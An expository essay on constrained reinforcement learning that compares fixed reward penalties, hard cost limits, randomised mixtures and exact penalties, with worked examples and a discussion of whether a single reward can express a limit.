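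The number comes from a counting argument like the one *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) uses for episodes of fixed length. In a discounted problem with S states and A actions, where an episode can start in any state, the occupancy measure consists of S × A shares, which must be nonnegative and satisfy S balance equations and n budgets. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the region defined by these conditions, where at least S × A of them hold as equalities. At most S + n of those equalities can be balance equations and budgets. The rest are shares equal to zero, so at most S + n shares are above zero. Each state needs one of these for the action taken there, which leaves at most n for additional actions.

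With a single budget, randomizing in one state is enough. *Average Age of Information with Hybrid ARQ under a Resource Constraint* (2017) studies a transmitter that has to keep a receiver's information fresh while limiting how often it transmits. An optimal policy mixes two deterministic policies that differ in at most one state. Both are optimal for the same multiplier, so they tie, as in the three-policy example.

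The agent can also do all its randomising at the start of an episode. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) cites a result that, with n constraints, the agent then needs to choose randomly among n + 1 deterministic policies, each differing from the next in one state.

The bound limits the number of states in which the agent randomises, but not how much return it would lose by never randomising. Szepesvári's post points out that this loss can be as large as the difference in return between the best and the worst policy.

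### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example in which every policy scores the same. An agent moves among three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. One solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends a third of its time in each region.

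To turn the requirements into a single reward, the designer gives the agent 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2. The result depends on the weights:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R0, the most it can. The remaining half is too little for two regions that need a third each.
- If the weights differ and the larger is at least 1, the agent neglects the region with the smaller weight.
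- If the weights are equal and above 1, the agent spends essentially no time in R0. The paper skips this case. An agent that settled in R1 or R2 by the toss of a coin would meet both requirements on average, but would earn nothing for R0.
- If both weights are exactly 1, every step earns 1 wherever the agent is, so all policies tie.

The paper states that no fixed combination of the rewards can ensure that the agent learns a satisfactory policy. More precisely, no choice of weights makes the set of policies that maximize the weighted reward the same as the set of constrained optima. When both weights are 1, the constrained optimum maximizes the weighted reward, but so does a policy that stays in R1 forever. An agent with a constant reward might also happen to monitor the regions correctly without the reward causing it to.

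The coin-tossing policy randomises in three states, although there are only two constraints. This does not contradict the bound, because the proof for long-run averages assumes that every deterministic policy settles into the same set of recurring states wherever it starts. Here a policy can settle in R1 or R2, depending on its starting state.

An agent with memory can also spend a third of its time in each region without randomising, by repeating the route R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2. With fixed weights, however, this route is no easier to select than the coin-tossing policy, because it is optimal only when both weights are 1, and every other policy is then optimal too.

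### When the agent may not randomise

Some designers cannot accept randomness at all. Szepesvári's post gives the example of a website where dice decide what each customer sees. Controlled pseudorandom numbers would make these decisions reproducible, but the decisions would still be hard to explain or justify to the customer.

If the agent must choose a single policy and cannot randomize, a fixed penalty can fail even without a tie. Suppose the reward of compromise drops from 0.9 to 0.7, its cost stays at 0.5, and the budget is 0.5. Compromise is then the best policy within the budget, with a reward of 0.7 against 0.6 for safe, but no penalty coefficient makes the agent choose it.

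| Penalty coefficient α | hack | weakened compromise | safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The weakened compromise beats hack only when α is above 0.6 and beats safe only when α is below 0.2, so no α makes it the best policy. It comes closest at α = 0.4, where it scores 0.1 less than the other two. With the original numbers and α = 0.6, the designer could find the constrained optimum by searching among the highest-scoring policies. Here that search would fail, because the policy the designer wants is never one of them.

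The shortfall arises because the weakened compromise lies in a dent in the set of available policies. An even mixture of hack and safe has an average cost of 0.5 and an average reward of 0.8, which puts the compromise 0.1 below the line between them. The lowest upper bound from any multiplier is also 0.8, but the best single policy within the limit earns only 0.7. This difference is called a duality gap. If the agent may randomise, the gap disappears and the mixture is a better choice than the compromise. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a general version of this result for fair decision-making, where randomising fills in the dents among deterministic policies.

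Memory can also fill dents. In an example from *Divide and Conquer* (2024), an agent without memory or randomness must either always collect or always deliver, and earns 3/(1 − γ) on one objective and nothing on the other. If it remembers its last action, it can alternate and earn 3/(1 − γ²) on one and 3γ/(1 − γ²) on the other. With γ = 0.9, that is about 15.8 and 14.2, instead of 30 and 0. The two returns still add up to 30, so with equal weights the alternating policy only ties with the two extreme ones.

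Another option is to replace the weighted sum with a Tchebycheff score, which ranks each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, here a reward of 1 at zero cost. The weakened compromise falls short by 0.3 in reward and 0.5 in cost. With a weight of 1 on reward and 0.6 on cost, its largest shortfall is 0.3, compared with 0.6 for hack and 0.4 for safe, so it ranks first. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several objectives, reports that a smoothed version of this score was the most robust of the methods tried when the frontier had deep dents. But the ideal point is not usually known in advance, and the benchmark has to estimate it during training. The weights still don't include the budget, so the designer would have to search for the right weights as before.

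Stating the limit as a constraint identifies the right deterministic policy, but that policy can be very hard to find. Szepesvári's post, drawing on work by Eugene Feinberg, shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The proof uses the problem of finding a round trip through a network of one-way streets that visits each of N junctions exactly once. Suppose an agent earns 1 whenever it leaves its home junction. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps earns a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ^m). Two constraints that together require this total to be exactly 1/(1 − γ^N) therefore force a complete tour. If the agent may randomise, the corresponding check is a linear program, which computers can usually solve quickly.

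### The cosine and sine example

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which nearly the whole frontier is a dent. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x allowed, where sin x = ε. If ε = 0.5, the best x is π/6, and cos x is about 0.87.

With a fixed penalty c, the task is to minimise cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, the solution is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, the solution is x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, its worst value. At c = 1 these two solutions tie. No value of c gives π/6 or any other point between 0 and π/2.

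Ramirez and colleagues also try the multiplier derived from calculus for the constrained solution, ε/√(1 − ε²), which is about 0.58 for ε = 0.5. With this weight, the penalised objective is 1 at x = 0, about 1.15 at the constrained solution, x = π/6, and about 0.58 at x = π/2. The constrained solution is therefore the worst point in the range. This happens because the multiplier is chosen to make the penalised objective flat at the constrained solution, and a curve can be flat at a maximum as well as at a minimum.

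Randomising would help here too, because choosing x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 otherwise gives an average of 0.5 for both functions, which meets the limit and beats 0.87. The example therefore does not carry over to a CMDP in which the agent may use any randomised policy, because the frontier then has no dents. It is more relevant to a designer who has to deploy a single neural network, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not generally average their behaviour. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that it is difficult to find one set of parameters that reproduces an average of several policies.

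Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties in convex problems, provided that the designer knows the correct coefficients. But their supporting proposition shows only that the constrained optimum is one of the solutions to the penalised problem. A CMDP is convex when written in terms of occupancy measures, yet with the original three policies and a coefficient of 0.6, another solution uses twice the budget.

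## Whether any single reward could express a limit

All the failures described so far concern rewards of the form r − αc, in which cost has a fixed weight. A designer could instead use any other function of the state and the action as the reward, and some of these functions select options that no fixed weight selects. For example, if the agent may not randomise, no penalty coefficient selects the weakened compromise, but a reward of 1 for the compromise and 0 for hack and safe does.

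A similar reward can be written for any deterministic policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the question of what a reward can express "rather trivial" if a task is just a single such policy. But a designer must already know the constrained optimal policy to write this reward. The new reward also ignores r and c, so the agent would keep choosing the compromise even if its cost later rose above the budget.

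When the best policy under the constraint is a mixture, no reward on the same states and actions makes it the only optimal policy, even if the designer knows the mixture in advance.

### The mixture argument

With the original three policies and a budget of 0.25, the even mixture of the compromise and safe policies ranks above either policy alone under the constraint, because the compromise policy exceeds the budget and the safe policy earns less than the mixture.

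Now let R be any reward function, and write V for the expected return under R. Whatever R is, the mixture's return is the average of its parts' returns:

V(mixture) = ½ V(compromise) + ½ V(safe)

An average of two numbers cannot exceed both of them, so one of the two policies must score at least as high as the mixture under R. The mixture can therefore at best tie for the optimum, as it does at λ*.

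The argument also applies to long episodes in which the agent randomises in individual states, because the agent's occupancy measure is still a weighted average of the occupancy measures of deterministic policies.

Even a score that depends on everything that happened in an episode does not express a limit on average cost. Suppose the designer imposes a heavy penalty on every episode whose cost exceeds 0.25. Each compromise episode has a cost of 0.5 and incurs the penalty, so the agent always chooses safe. The penalty therefore enforces a limit on each episode, which is stricter than a limit on the average.

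A formula can pick out the mixture if it uses the average cost itself. With

J_r − 10 × max(0, J_c − 0.25)

the mixture scores 0.75, safe 0.6, compromise −1.6 and hack −6.5. But this is a score for a whole policy. It cannot be broken down into rewards for single steps or episodes, because whether a costly episode is acceptable depends on how often the agent has others like it.

### The independence axiom

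The mixture argument is a case of a more general result about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which someone's preferences among gambles amount to maximising the average of a single number, called utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the four conditions. Completeness means that the person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity means that the preferences do not run in a circle. A limit violates the other two, independence and continuity.

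Independence requires that if A is at least as good as B, then mixing each with the same third option C, in the same proportions, does not reverse the order. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to a coin flip between a banana and chocolate.

Under a budget of 0.25, safe is better than compromise. The order reverses if we mix each one half and half with safe. Mixing safe with itself changes nothing, so it still earns 0.6, while the even mixture of compromise and safe earns 0.75 and stays within the budget.

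Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the even mixture, B safe and C hack. The even mixture is already at the limit, so a gamble with any chance of C breaks the limit and is worse than B. A gamble with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

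Bowling and colleagues give examples of both violations using four two-step histories. Their continuity example mistakenly treats one history as infeasible when it meets the constraint. Replacing that history with any of the other three fixes the argument.

### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* objects that a constrained MDP is generally not equivalent to any MDP with the same states and actions, so the hypothesis seems too narrow for problems with limits. But Szepesvári also reads the hypothesis as advice to work on single-reward problems first. He supports a version of that advice, because algorithms for a single reward can be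 reused in constrained problems if a separate procedure keeps adjusting the weights.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) puts forward a bolder, unproven hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In a passage quoted by Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *Scalar reward is not enough*, the earlier paper states that a single reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. A limit is not a weighted combination, so the passage gives no reason to think that a reward can express a limit.

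Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent should receive a list of rewards, one for each objective. Silver and colleagues had described methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list with one entry. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when the designer changes the trade-off, while an agent that has only received the combined number has little information to help it adapt. This would help a designer who lowers a budget from 0.5 to 0.25.

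Their theoretical objections are less decisive for limits. One concerns dents in the frontier, which matter only if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Another is that a single number cannot represent a strict order of priority, in which any improvement in the first objective outweighs everything else, but a limit is not a strict priority. If low cost had strict priority, the safe policy would be best whatever the budget. With a budget of 0.5, the constrained optimum is instead the compromise policy.

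Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a reward can express if it depends only on the current step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they found tasks that no such reward can express. In one example with two states and two actions, the agent should take a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions equally good in each state, so taking the same action in both states is also optimal.

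Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic policies and leave CMDPs to Szepesvári, but a limit on cost can produce the same pattern. Suppose an episode passes through two states, and in each the agent can take a risk that earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. With a budget of 1 and no discounting, the two best deterministic policies each take the risk in just one of the states. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to take the risk in both states, for a total cost of 2, which exceeds the budget.

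Such failures are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets were impossible to express with a reward, and the share that could be expressed fell as the policies within a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both, so the designer may need to know which environment the agent will face.

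To state exactly when the hypothesis holds, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition to the four above. When the same step is added before two continuations, a designer's preference between them may weaken, but only by a factor that depends on that step. They prove that a reward for single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the designer's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five conditions.

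The task of taking a different action in each state violates only the fifth condition, and a reward that can depend on the earlier action can express that task. Limits on average cost violate independence and continuity, so even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express them, as the mixture argument shows.

Skalse and Abate prove the most direct result about constraints. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to have the right optimum, because training in a complex environment usually ends with a suboptimal policy. Suppose the designer ranks policies by their expected returns under several rewards. If any single reward on the same states and actions reproduces this ranking, some weighted sum of the original rewards does too.

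It follows that no reward reproduces the ranking set by a limit, except in degenerate cases. In this version of the ranking, any policy within the limit beats any policy outside it. Policies within the limit rank by reward, and those outside rank by how close they are to the limit. In the three-policy example with a budget of 0.25, the ranking from worst to best is hack, compromise, safe, even mixture. A penalty with α = 1 gives the first three scores of 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which is the right order, but it gives the mixture 0.5, below safe instead of above it.

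A reward can fail this standard and still have the right optimum. With a budget of 0.5 and α = 0.5, compromise scores 0.65 and is correctly the only optimum. A policy that hacks in a tenth of the episodes and compromises in the rest has a cost of 0.55, which is over the budget, so it should rank below safe. But it scores 0.635, and safe scores 0.6. A designer who expects training to find the optimum can ignore this error. If training may stop early, though, the agent could end up slightly over the budget with a higher score than safe.

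### The case for trading

The mathematics doesn't show whether the reward hypothesis or the limit is mistaken. Someone who thinks rationality requires independence and continuity can reply that a designer who insists on a hard limit has incoherent preferences.

Taken literally, a limit can imply two strange judgements that few people would defend together. With a budget of 0.25, a policy with reward 0.75 and cost 0.25 beats one with reward 100 and cost 0.2501. A policy with reward 0.7501 and cost 0.25 also beats one with reward 0.75 and no cost. A designer who trades reward against cost at a fixed rate would have to value a unit of cost at more than 992,500 units of reward to agree with the first judgement, and at less than 0.0004 units to agree with the second.

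If preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and depend only on expected reward and expected cost, they amount to maximising a weighted sum of the two, with a finite exchange rate between them. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to a similar 1955 result by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group's utility is the same for any two gambles that every member values equally, it must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

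The coin toss is also hard to defend. Suppose it comes up heads and the agent is about to follow compromise, which the designer considers unacceptable on its own. If the designer stepped in every time, the agent would always follow safe and earn 0.6. Szepesvári's post mentions self-driving cars as a case where randomness would be hard to justify, and most passengers would worry about a car that takes more risks on trips when a coin lands heads. A designer who doesn't think the mixture improves on safe has no reason to accept the mixture argument, which assumes that it does.

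The mixture looks much more reasonable when the limit applies to a total over many episodes. Suppose a company runs 1,000 episodes a day and may incur a total cost of 250. Following compromise in 500 of them uses exactly the allowance. No single episode is unacceptable, and the coin is only a way of sharing out the allowance, so a fixed schedule would work equally well. The company's preferences about whole days can satisfy all four conditions, with a utility that drops sharply once the total passes 250. But that utility depends on the whole day's total, so a reward for single episodes cannot reproduce it unless the state includes the running total.

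A hard limit can be rational, because it may reflect a coherent preference about a total that the reward for one episode cannot express.

### Prices and quantities

A designer may also suspect that harm grows with cost but, because nobody has measured how fast, pick a limit that seems sensible, such as 0.25. It might then seem better to estimate the harm per unit of cost and subtract the estimated harm from the agent's reward.

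Economists know this as the choice between a price and a quantity, such as a tax on pollution or a cap on it. Martin Weitzman analysed it in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). If the regulator knows everything, a tax and a cap can achieve the same result. Under uncertainty, the better choice depends on whether the benefit of one more unit or the harm it does changes faster as the quantity changes.

The reasoning carries over to an agent whose frontier is a smooth curve. Let x be its average cost, and suppose one more unit of cost brings a reward of

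3 + u − 2x

where u is either +0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability. The agent learns u, but the designer has to choose a budget or a coefficient beforehand. On average the extra reward at x = 0.25 is 2.5 per unit. If the extra harm there is also 2.5 per unit, a budget of 0.25 and a coefficient of 2.5 look equally good.

With the budget, the agent's cost x is 0.25 whether u is positive or negative. With the coefficient, the agent increases x until another unit of cost would bring only 2.5 in reward, so x is 0.35 if u is positive and 0.15 if it is negative. If every unit of cost does 2.5 of harm whatever the total, the agent is right to adjust, and the coefficient does better than the budget by 0.01 on average. If the harm of an extra unit rises quickly with the total, at 10 times x, the coefficient does worse by 0.04 on average.

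In general, let b be the rate at which the extra reward falls as x grows, k the rate at which the extra harm rises, and σ² the variance of u. The average advantage of the coefficient over the budget is

σ²(b − k) / (2b²)

The coefficient is better if k is smaller than b, and the budget is better if k is larger.

Uncertainty about the harm per unit of cost does not by itself favour either method. If the harm per unit turns out to be higher than expected everywhere, and this is unrelated to u, both methods have the same average loss. Whether each additional unit of cost does more harm than the last matters more.

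A fixed coefficient is also risky when the frontier is nearly straight, because the agent's cost shifts by u/b, which becomes very large when b is small. In the three-policy example, the frontier consists of straight pieces, so b is zero along each one, and a tiny change in reward near α = 0.6 can move the cost from 0 to 0.5. Such a shift is harmless only if the harm per unit of cost is constant, in which case a coefficient equal to that harm is right whatever the shape of the frontier.

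### Requirements and preferences

Ramirez and colleagues instead ask designers to decide first whether a quantity is a requirement or a preference. A solution that violates a requirement is unacceptable however well it performs otherwise, while a preference can be traded off against other goals. They advise against adopting constraints just because methods for handling them exist, since a hard limit can separate acceptable from unacceptable solutions more sharply than the problem justifies.

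The table shows reward minus harm for the three policies in two cases. In the first, the threshold is real. A factory discharges waste into a lake that can absorb an average of 0.25 a day without harm, but above that the fish die, which counts as a loss of 10. In the second, the designer picked 0.25 because it was a round number, and each unit of cost does 0.4 of harm at any level.

| Policy | Real threshold at 0.25 | Steady harm of 0.4 per unit |
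|---|---|---|
| hack | −9 | 0.6 |
| compromise | −9.1 | 0.7 |
| even mixture of compromise and safe | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| safe | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For the lake, the constraint selects the best policy. A coefficient between 0.2 and 0.6 selects the compromise policy, which kills the fish, while one above 0.6 selects the safe policy, which loses 0.15 relative to the best policy. Setting the coefficient too high is therefore better than setting it too low. With steady harm, the compromise policy is best, and a coefficient of 0.4 selects it, while the constraint selects the mixture and loses 0.05.

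A real threshold doesn't always require a limit on the average, though. If a drug is toxic above a dose of 0.25, giving half the patients 0.5 and the other half nothing keeps the average at 0.25 but poisons half of them. The limit has to apply to each patient, and a single ordinary reward expresses it with a large penalty for each overdose, even though this threshold is as much a requirement as the one for the lake.

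An arbitrary limit can also matter because people have agreed on it. The harm from pollution may rise smoothly through 0.25, but if the factory's permit sets the limit there, an inspector can measure the discharge and compare it with the limit. The inspector could not check a coefficient of 0.6 this way without knowing the rewards and the frontier. Ramirez and colleagues similarly argue that a fixed penalty weakens accountability, because the designer checks the requirement only after training, when it is tempting to relax it for a modest gain in performance.

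This is a good reason to state the limit explicitly, even where the harm has no threshold, but it doesn't make the limit absolute. Ramirez and colleagues themselves note that people often tolerate small numerical violations in practice, which suggests that most designers would accept a slight violation for a large enough finite gain in reward.

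## When a fixed penalty does enforce the limit

In the three-policy example, any coefficient above 0.6 keeps the agent within the budget of 0.25, because the safe policy then has the highest score. More generally, if at least one policy has a cost strictly below the budget, a large enough coefficient rules out every policy that exceeds the budget, and the designer can often calculate such a coefficient in advance. The agent usually earns less reward as a result. When the budget is exactly zero, no coefficient is large enough in some environments.

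### A coefficient that is large enough

Suppose the designer knows a policy with return R0 and cost C0, where C0 is below the budget d, and knows that no policy has a return above Rmax. Then every policy that maximises J_r − αJ_c is feasible if α is positive and

α ≥ (Rmax − R0) / (d − C0)

To prove this, let w be a policy with the highest score. It scores at least as high as the known policy:

J_r(w) − αJ_c(w) ≥ R0 − αC0

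Rearranging, and using the fact that w earns at most Rmax, gives

J_c(w) ≤ C0 + (Rmax − R0)/α

If α meets the condition, the last term is at most d − C0, so the cost of w is at most d. Like Everett's theorem, this argument requires no assumptions about how the policies work, and it holds whether or not the agent may randomise.

The numerator is the most the agent could gain by abandoning the known policy, and the denominator is the extra cost it can incur before it reaches the limit. With the penalty weight set to this ratio, no policy that exceeds the limit can score higher than the known policy.

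With safe as the known policy, the formula gives (1 − 0.6)/0.25 = 1.6, although any coefficient above 0.6 is enough. The formula's figure is higher because it allows for policies the designer doesn't know about. Such a policy could have a reward of 1 and a cost just over 0.25, and ruling it out takes a coefficient of almost 1.6. The higher coefficient therefore also protects against surprises such as the late discovery of compromise, which made a coefficient of 0.5 too small. With α = 1.6, a new policy can take the agent over the budget only if it earns more than 1.

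The required facts are often available. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) calls the existence of a strictly feasible policy a mild condition, since designers usually know one beforehand. For a robot, that policy might be to stand still. An upper bound on the return follows from an upper bound on the reward per step. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the return is at most 100. If standing still has zero reward and zero cost, and the budget is 5, a coefficient of 100/5 = 20 is enough.

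The sufficient coefficient grows in proportion to the rewards, as the hacking threshold does. It also doubles if the designer halves all costs and the budget. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports an effect of this kind for an agent that had to explore widely while avoiding holes. When the cost for holes was lower, the penalty needed a larger coefficient to get similar results.

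A smaller coefficient is enough if the designer knows the return of the constrained optimum. Any α above the optimal multiplier λ* makes every top-scoring policy feasible, and *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a bound on λ* that has the same form as the one above, with that return in place of Rmax. However, a designer who knew that return would already have solved much of the problem. In the example, the bound is (0.75 − 0.6)/0.25 = 0.6, which is exactly λ*.

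The guarantee is only that the agent stays within the limit. With α = 1.6, the agent earns 0.6 instead of 0.75, because the penalty applies to all cost, including the 0.25 that the designer was willing to accept.

This loss depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose instead that the agent can choose any cost c between 0 and 1 and earns √c. Its score is √c − αc, which is highest where the slope of √c equals α:

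1/(2√c) = α, so c = 1/(4α²)

For α below 0.5, the agent chooses c = 1. With a budget of 0.25, α = 1 gives a cost of exactly 0.25, and no other choice scores as high. The fixed penalty then works as well as a constraint. Because the frontier is curved, each coefficient has a single best point on it, and the agent has no reason to randomise. But the designer still has to find the right coefficient. The general bound gives α = 4, at which the agent uses only a sixteenth of the budget.

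### Safe value functions

If something must never happen, the budget is zero. A large coefficient then need not make the agent give up any reward it could have earned within the limit, as in the three-policy example with a budget of 0.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general version for controlling systems such as robots. The designer marks some states as failures and charges a penalty p for entering one. From some other states, the agent can no longer avoid failure. For example, a car that is too close to a wall to brake in time will crash whatever the driver does. The remaining states, from which the agent can avoid failure forever, make up what control theorists call the viability kernel.

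Massiani and colleagues show that there is a finite penalty p* above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever it starts in the viability kernel. These policies also collect as much reward as any policy that avoids failure. Raising the penalty further does not change this, because it lowers only the scores of policies that fail.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that every doomed state leads to failure within a fixed number of steps, T_f, whatever the agent does. Without the last condition, the agent might be able to postpone failure until discounting made the penalty negligible. Even with that condition, if failure comes T_f steps after the agent enters a doomed state, the penalty p is worth only γ^T_f × p on entry, so p has to grow in proportion to 1/γ^T_f. For a delay of ten steps, this factor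 is about 1.1 with γ = 0.99 but about 165 with γ = 0.6.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses 1 unit of reward per unit of time until it reaches the far end, gains 1 per unit of time while falling off the edge, and receives the penalty when it hits the ground. With the settings in their plots, where the fall takes one unit of time, their formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4. If the fall took three units, the minimum would be about 39. They conclude that when one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one, which here would mean penalising the robot for leaving the shelf.

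The penalty needed also depends on the reward. In a simulation with γ = 0.6, a satellite has to avoid both crashing and drifting out of radio range. If it earns 1 for being at its target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty is enough. If it earns 1 whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite can earn rewards while moving too fast to avoid failure. A third reward, which is reduced for high speed and thruster use, requires a penalty of 136, because staying safe can itself lower the reward.

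Massiani and colleagues give an explicit formula for a sufficient penalty, but it is often impossible to use. It requires the time to failure, the highest reward in any doomed state and the lowest return of the best safe policy from any viable state. To find these, the designer has to know which states are doomed and, in effect, solve the constrained problem. For the satellite, they could do the calculation by brute force on a grid of 401 by 301 states. Elsewhere, a designer can guess a large penalty, because any penalty larger than a sufficient one also works in theory.

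The result depends on the budget being zero. If costs are never negative, an average cost of zero means that every episode has zero cost. The limit then removes the actions that lead out of the viability kernel, leaving an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy. If the designer allows a little risk, the problem of ties returns. In one of Massiani and colleagues' examples, the best policy within the risk limit takes a risky action with probability 0.1, but at the only penalty that makes this policy optimal, every other probability is equally good.

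Massiani and colleagues expect, but have not proved, a similar result when outcomes are partly random, provided that the agent can avoid failure whatever the disturbances. They also leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. A network that learns a low value for states from which failure is unavoidable may also underestimate the value of nearby safe states.

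### When no finite penalty is enough

A fixed penalty can fail to enforce a budget of zero, as it does for the agent that earns √c. That agent's cost is 1/(4α²), which is 0.0025 for α = 10 and 0.000025 for α = 100, but is not zero for any finite α. The slope of √c grows without limit as c approaches zero, so the first tiny amount of cost always earns more than the penalty takes away.

This doesn't contradict the result about the sufficient coefficient, which requires a policy that costs less than the budget, because no policy costs less than zero. The problem arises because the agent can choose actions with arbitrarily small harm. It can't arise with finitely many states and actions, because the frontier then consists of straight pieces, and any coefficient above the steepest slope selects the lowest attainable cost. For many purposes the problem is small, since a designer who can accept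 a cost of 0.01 needs only α = 5.

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for building limits into AI agents that use software tools, gives an example that looks more damaging. A safe action earns nothing. A risky action earns G with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it breaks a rule and incurs a penalty M. The risky action has the higher expected reward if

(1 − ε)G > εM, or equivalently ε < G/(G + M)

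So for any finite M, the agent breaks the rule if ε is small enough. Besanson concludes that in some settings no finite penalty can guarantee a hard constraint while preserving the original objective.

The example shows that no single penalty works in every setting, but not that every finite penalty fails in the same setting, because it fixes M first and then chooses ε. In any one setting ε is fixed, and any M above G(1 − ε)/ε makes the safe action the only best choice. With G = 1, the penalty has to exceed 99 if the violation happens once in a hundred tries, and 999 if it happens once in a thousand. If the agent instead had infinitely many risky actions that all earn G, with violation probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, every finite penalty would fail in the same setting, much as with √c.

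Besanson says that the example doesn't rule out a reward that could represent a constraint, so his scope is narrower than the headline claim suggests. He also raises a practical objection to very large penalties, which make the reward signal numerically hard to work with. The example is also a fair warning against setting M without knowing how rare the violation is. A constraint with a budget of zero excludes the risky action for any ε above zero, but only if someone knows that the action can break the rule. If ε is one in ten thousand, a thousand trials will reveal no violation about 90 per cent of the time.

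### Charging only for the excess

An ordinary penalty loses reward because it charges for cost that the budget allows. The designer can avoid this by charging only for the excess, as in the earlier formula with a weight of 10 that picked out the even mixture. With a general weight ρ, the score is

J_r − ρ × max(0, J_c − d)

A penalty weight of 1 is enough to enforce the limit. The even mixture, which is the constrained optimum, then scores 0.75, compromise 0.65, safe 0.6 and hack 0.25. No other mixture reaches 0.75, so the constrained optimum now has the highest score on its own.

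Mathematicians call this an exact penalty, because a finite weight gives exactly the constrained solution. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof for any ρ above λ*. At λ*, no policy's score J_r − λ*(J_c − d) exceeds the return of the constrained optimum. Replacing λ* with a larger ρ lowers the score of any policy over the budget, so that score falls below the constrained optimum's return. Policies within the budget incur no penalty, so the one with the highest return, the constrained optimum, has the highest score.

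The three-policy example shows that ρ = λ* is not enough. With ρ = 0.6, compromise scores 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.75 and ties with the even mixture. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduced exact penalties for this kind of policy training, but it mistakenly states that ρ = λ* is enough.

Setting ρ higher than necessary does not change the optimum, so ρ is much easier to choose than α. The sufficient coefficient of 1.6 is always at least as large as λ*, so the agent gets the full 0.75 with any ρ above 1.6. An ordinary penalty set with the same information guaranteed only feasibility, and the agent got 0.6.

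An excess penalty can also help if the agent cannot randomise. The weakened compromise earns 0.7 at a cost of 0.5, and no ordinary penalty coefficient selects it. Under an excess penalty with a budget of 0.5, it incurs no penalty and scores 0.7, while safe scores 0.6 and hack scores 1 − 0.5ρ. Any ρ above 0.6 therefore selects the compromise. This threshold is higher than λ*, which is 0.4 here, because Milosevic and colleagues' proof assumes a concave frontier, and this one is not concave without randomisation.

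The shape of the penalty matters. If the designer squares the excess, a small violation costs almost nothing. Just above the budget of 0.25, an excess of x brings 0.6x more reward and a penalty of ρx², so the agent chooses

x = 0.3/ρ

as long as ρ is at least 1.2. With ρ = 3 it exceeds the budget by 0.1, and with ρ = 30 by 0.01. It overshoots for every finite ρ. A designer who knew the slope of 0.6 could correct for this by aiming lower. With ρ = 3, a stated budget of 0.15 leads to an actual cost of 0.25.

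Another option, the logarithmic barrier, keeps the cost further below the limit than necessary. It adds the term β × log(d − J_c) to the return, and this term falls towards minus infinity as the cost J_c approaches the limit d. In the example, the agent's cost stops β/0.6 below the limit.

| Penalty | Weight | Cost chosen | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| on all cost | any α above 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| on the excess | any ρ above 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
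| on the squared excess | ρ = 3 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
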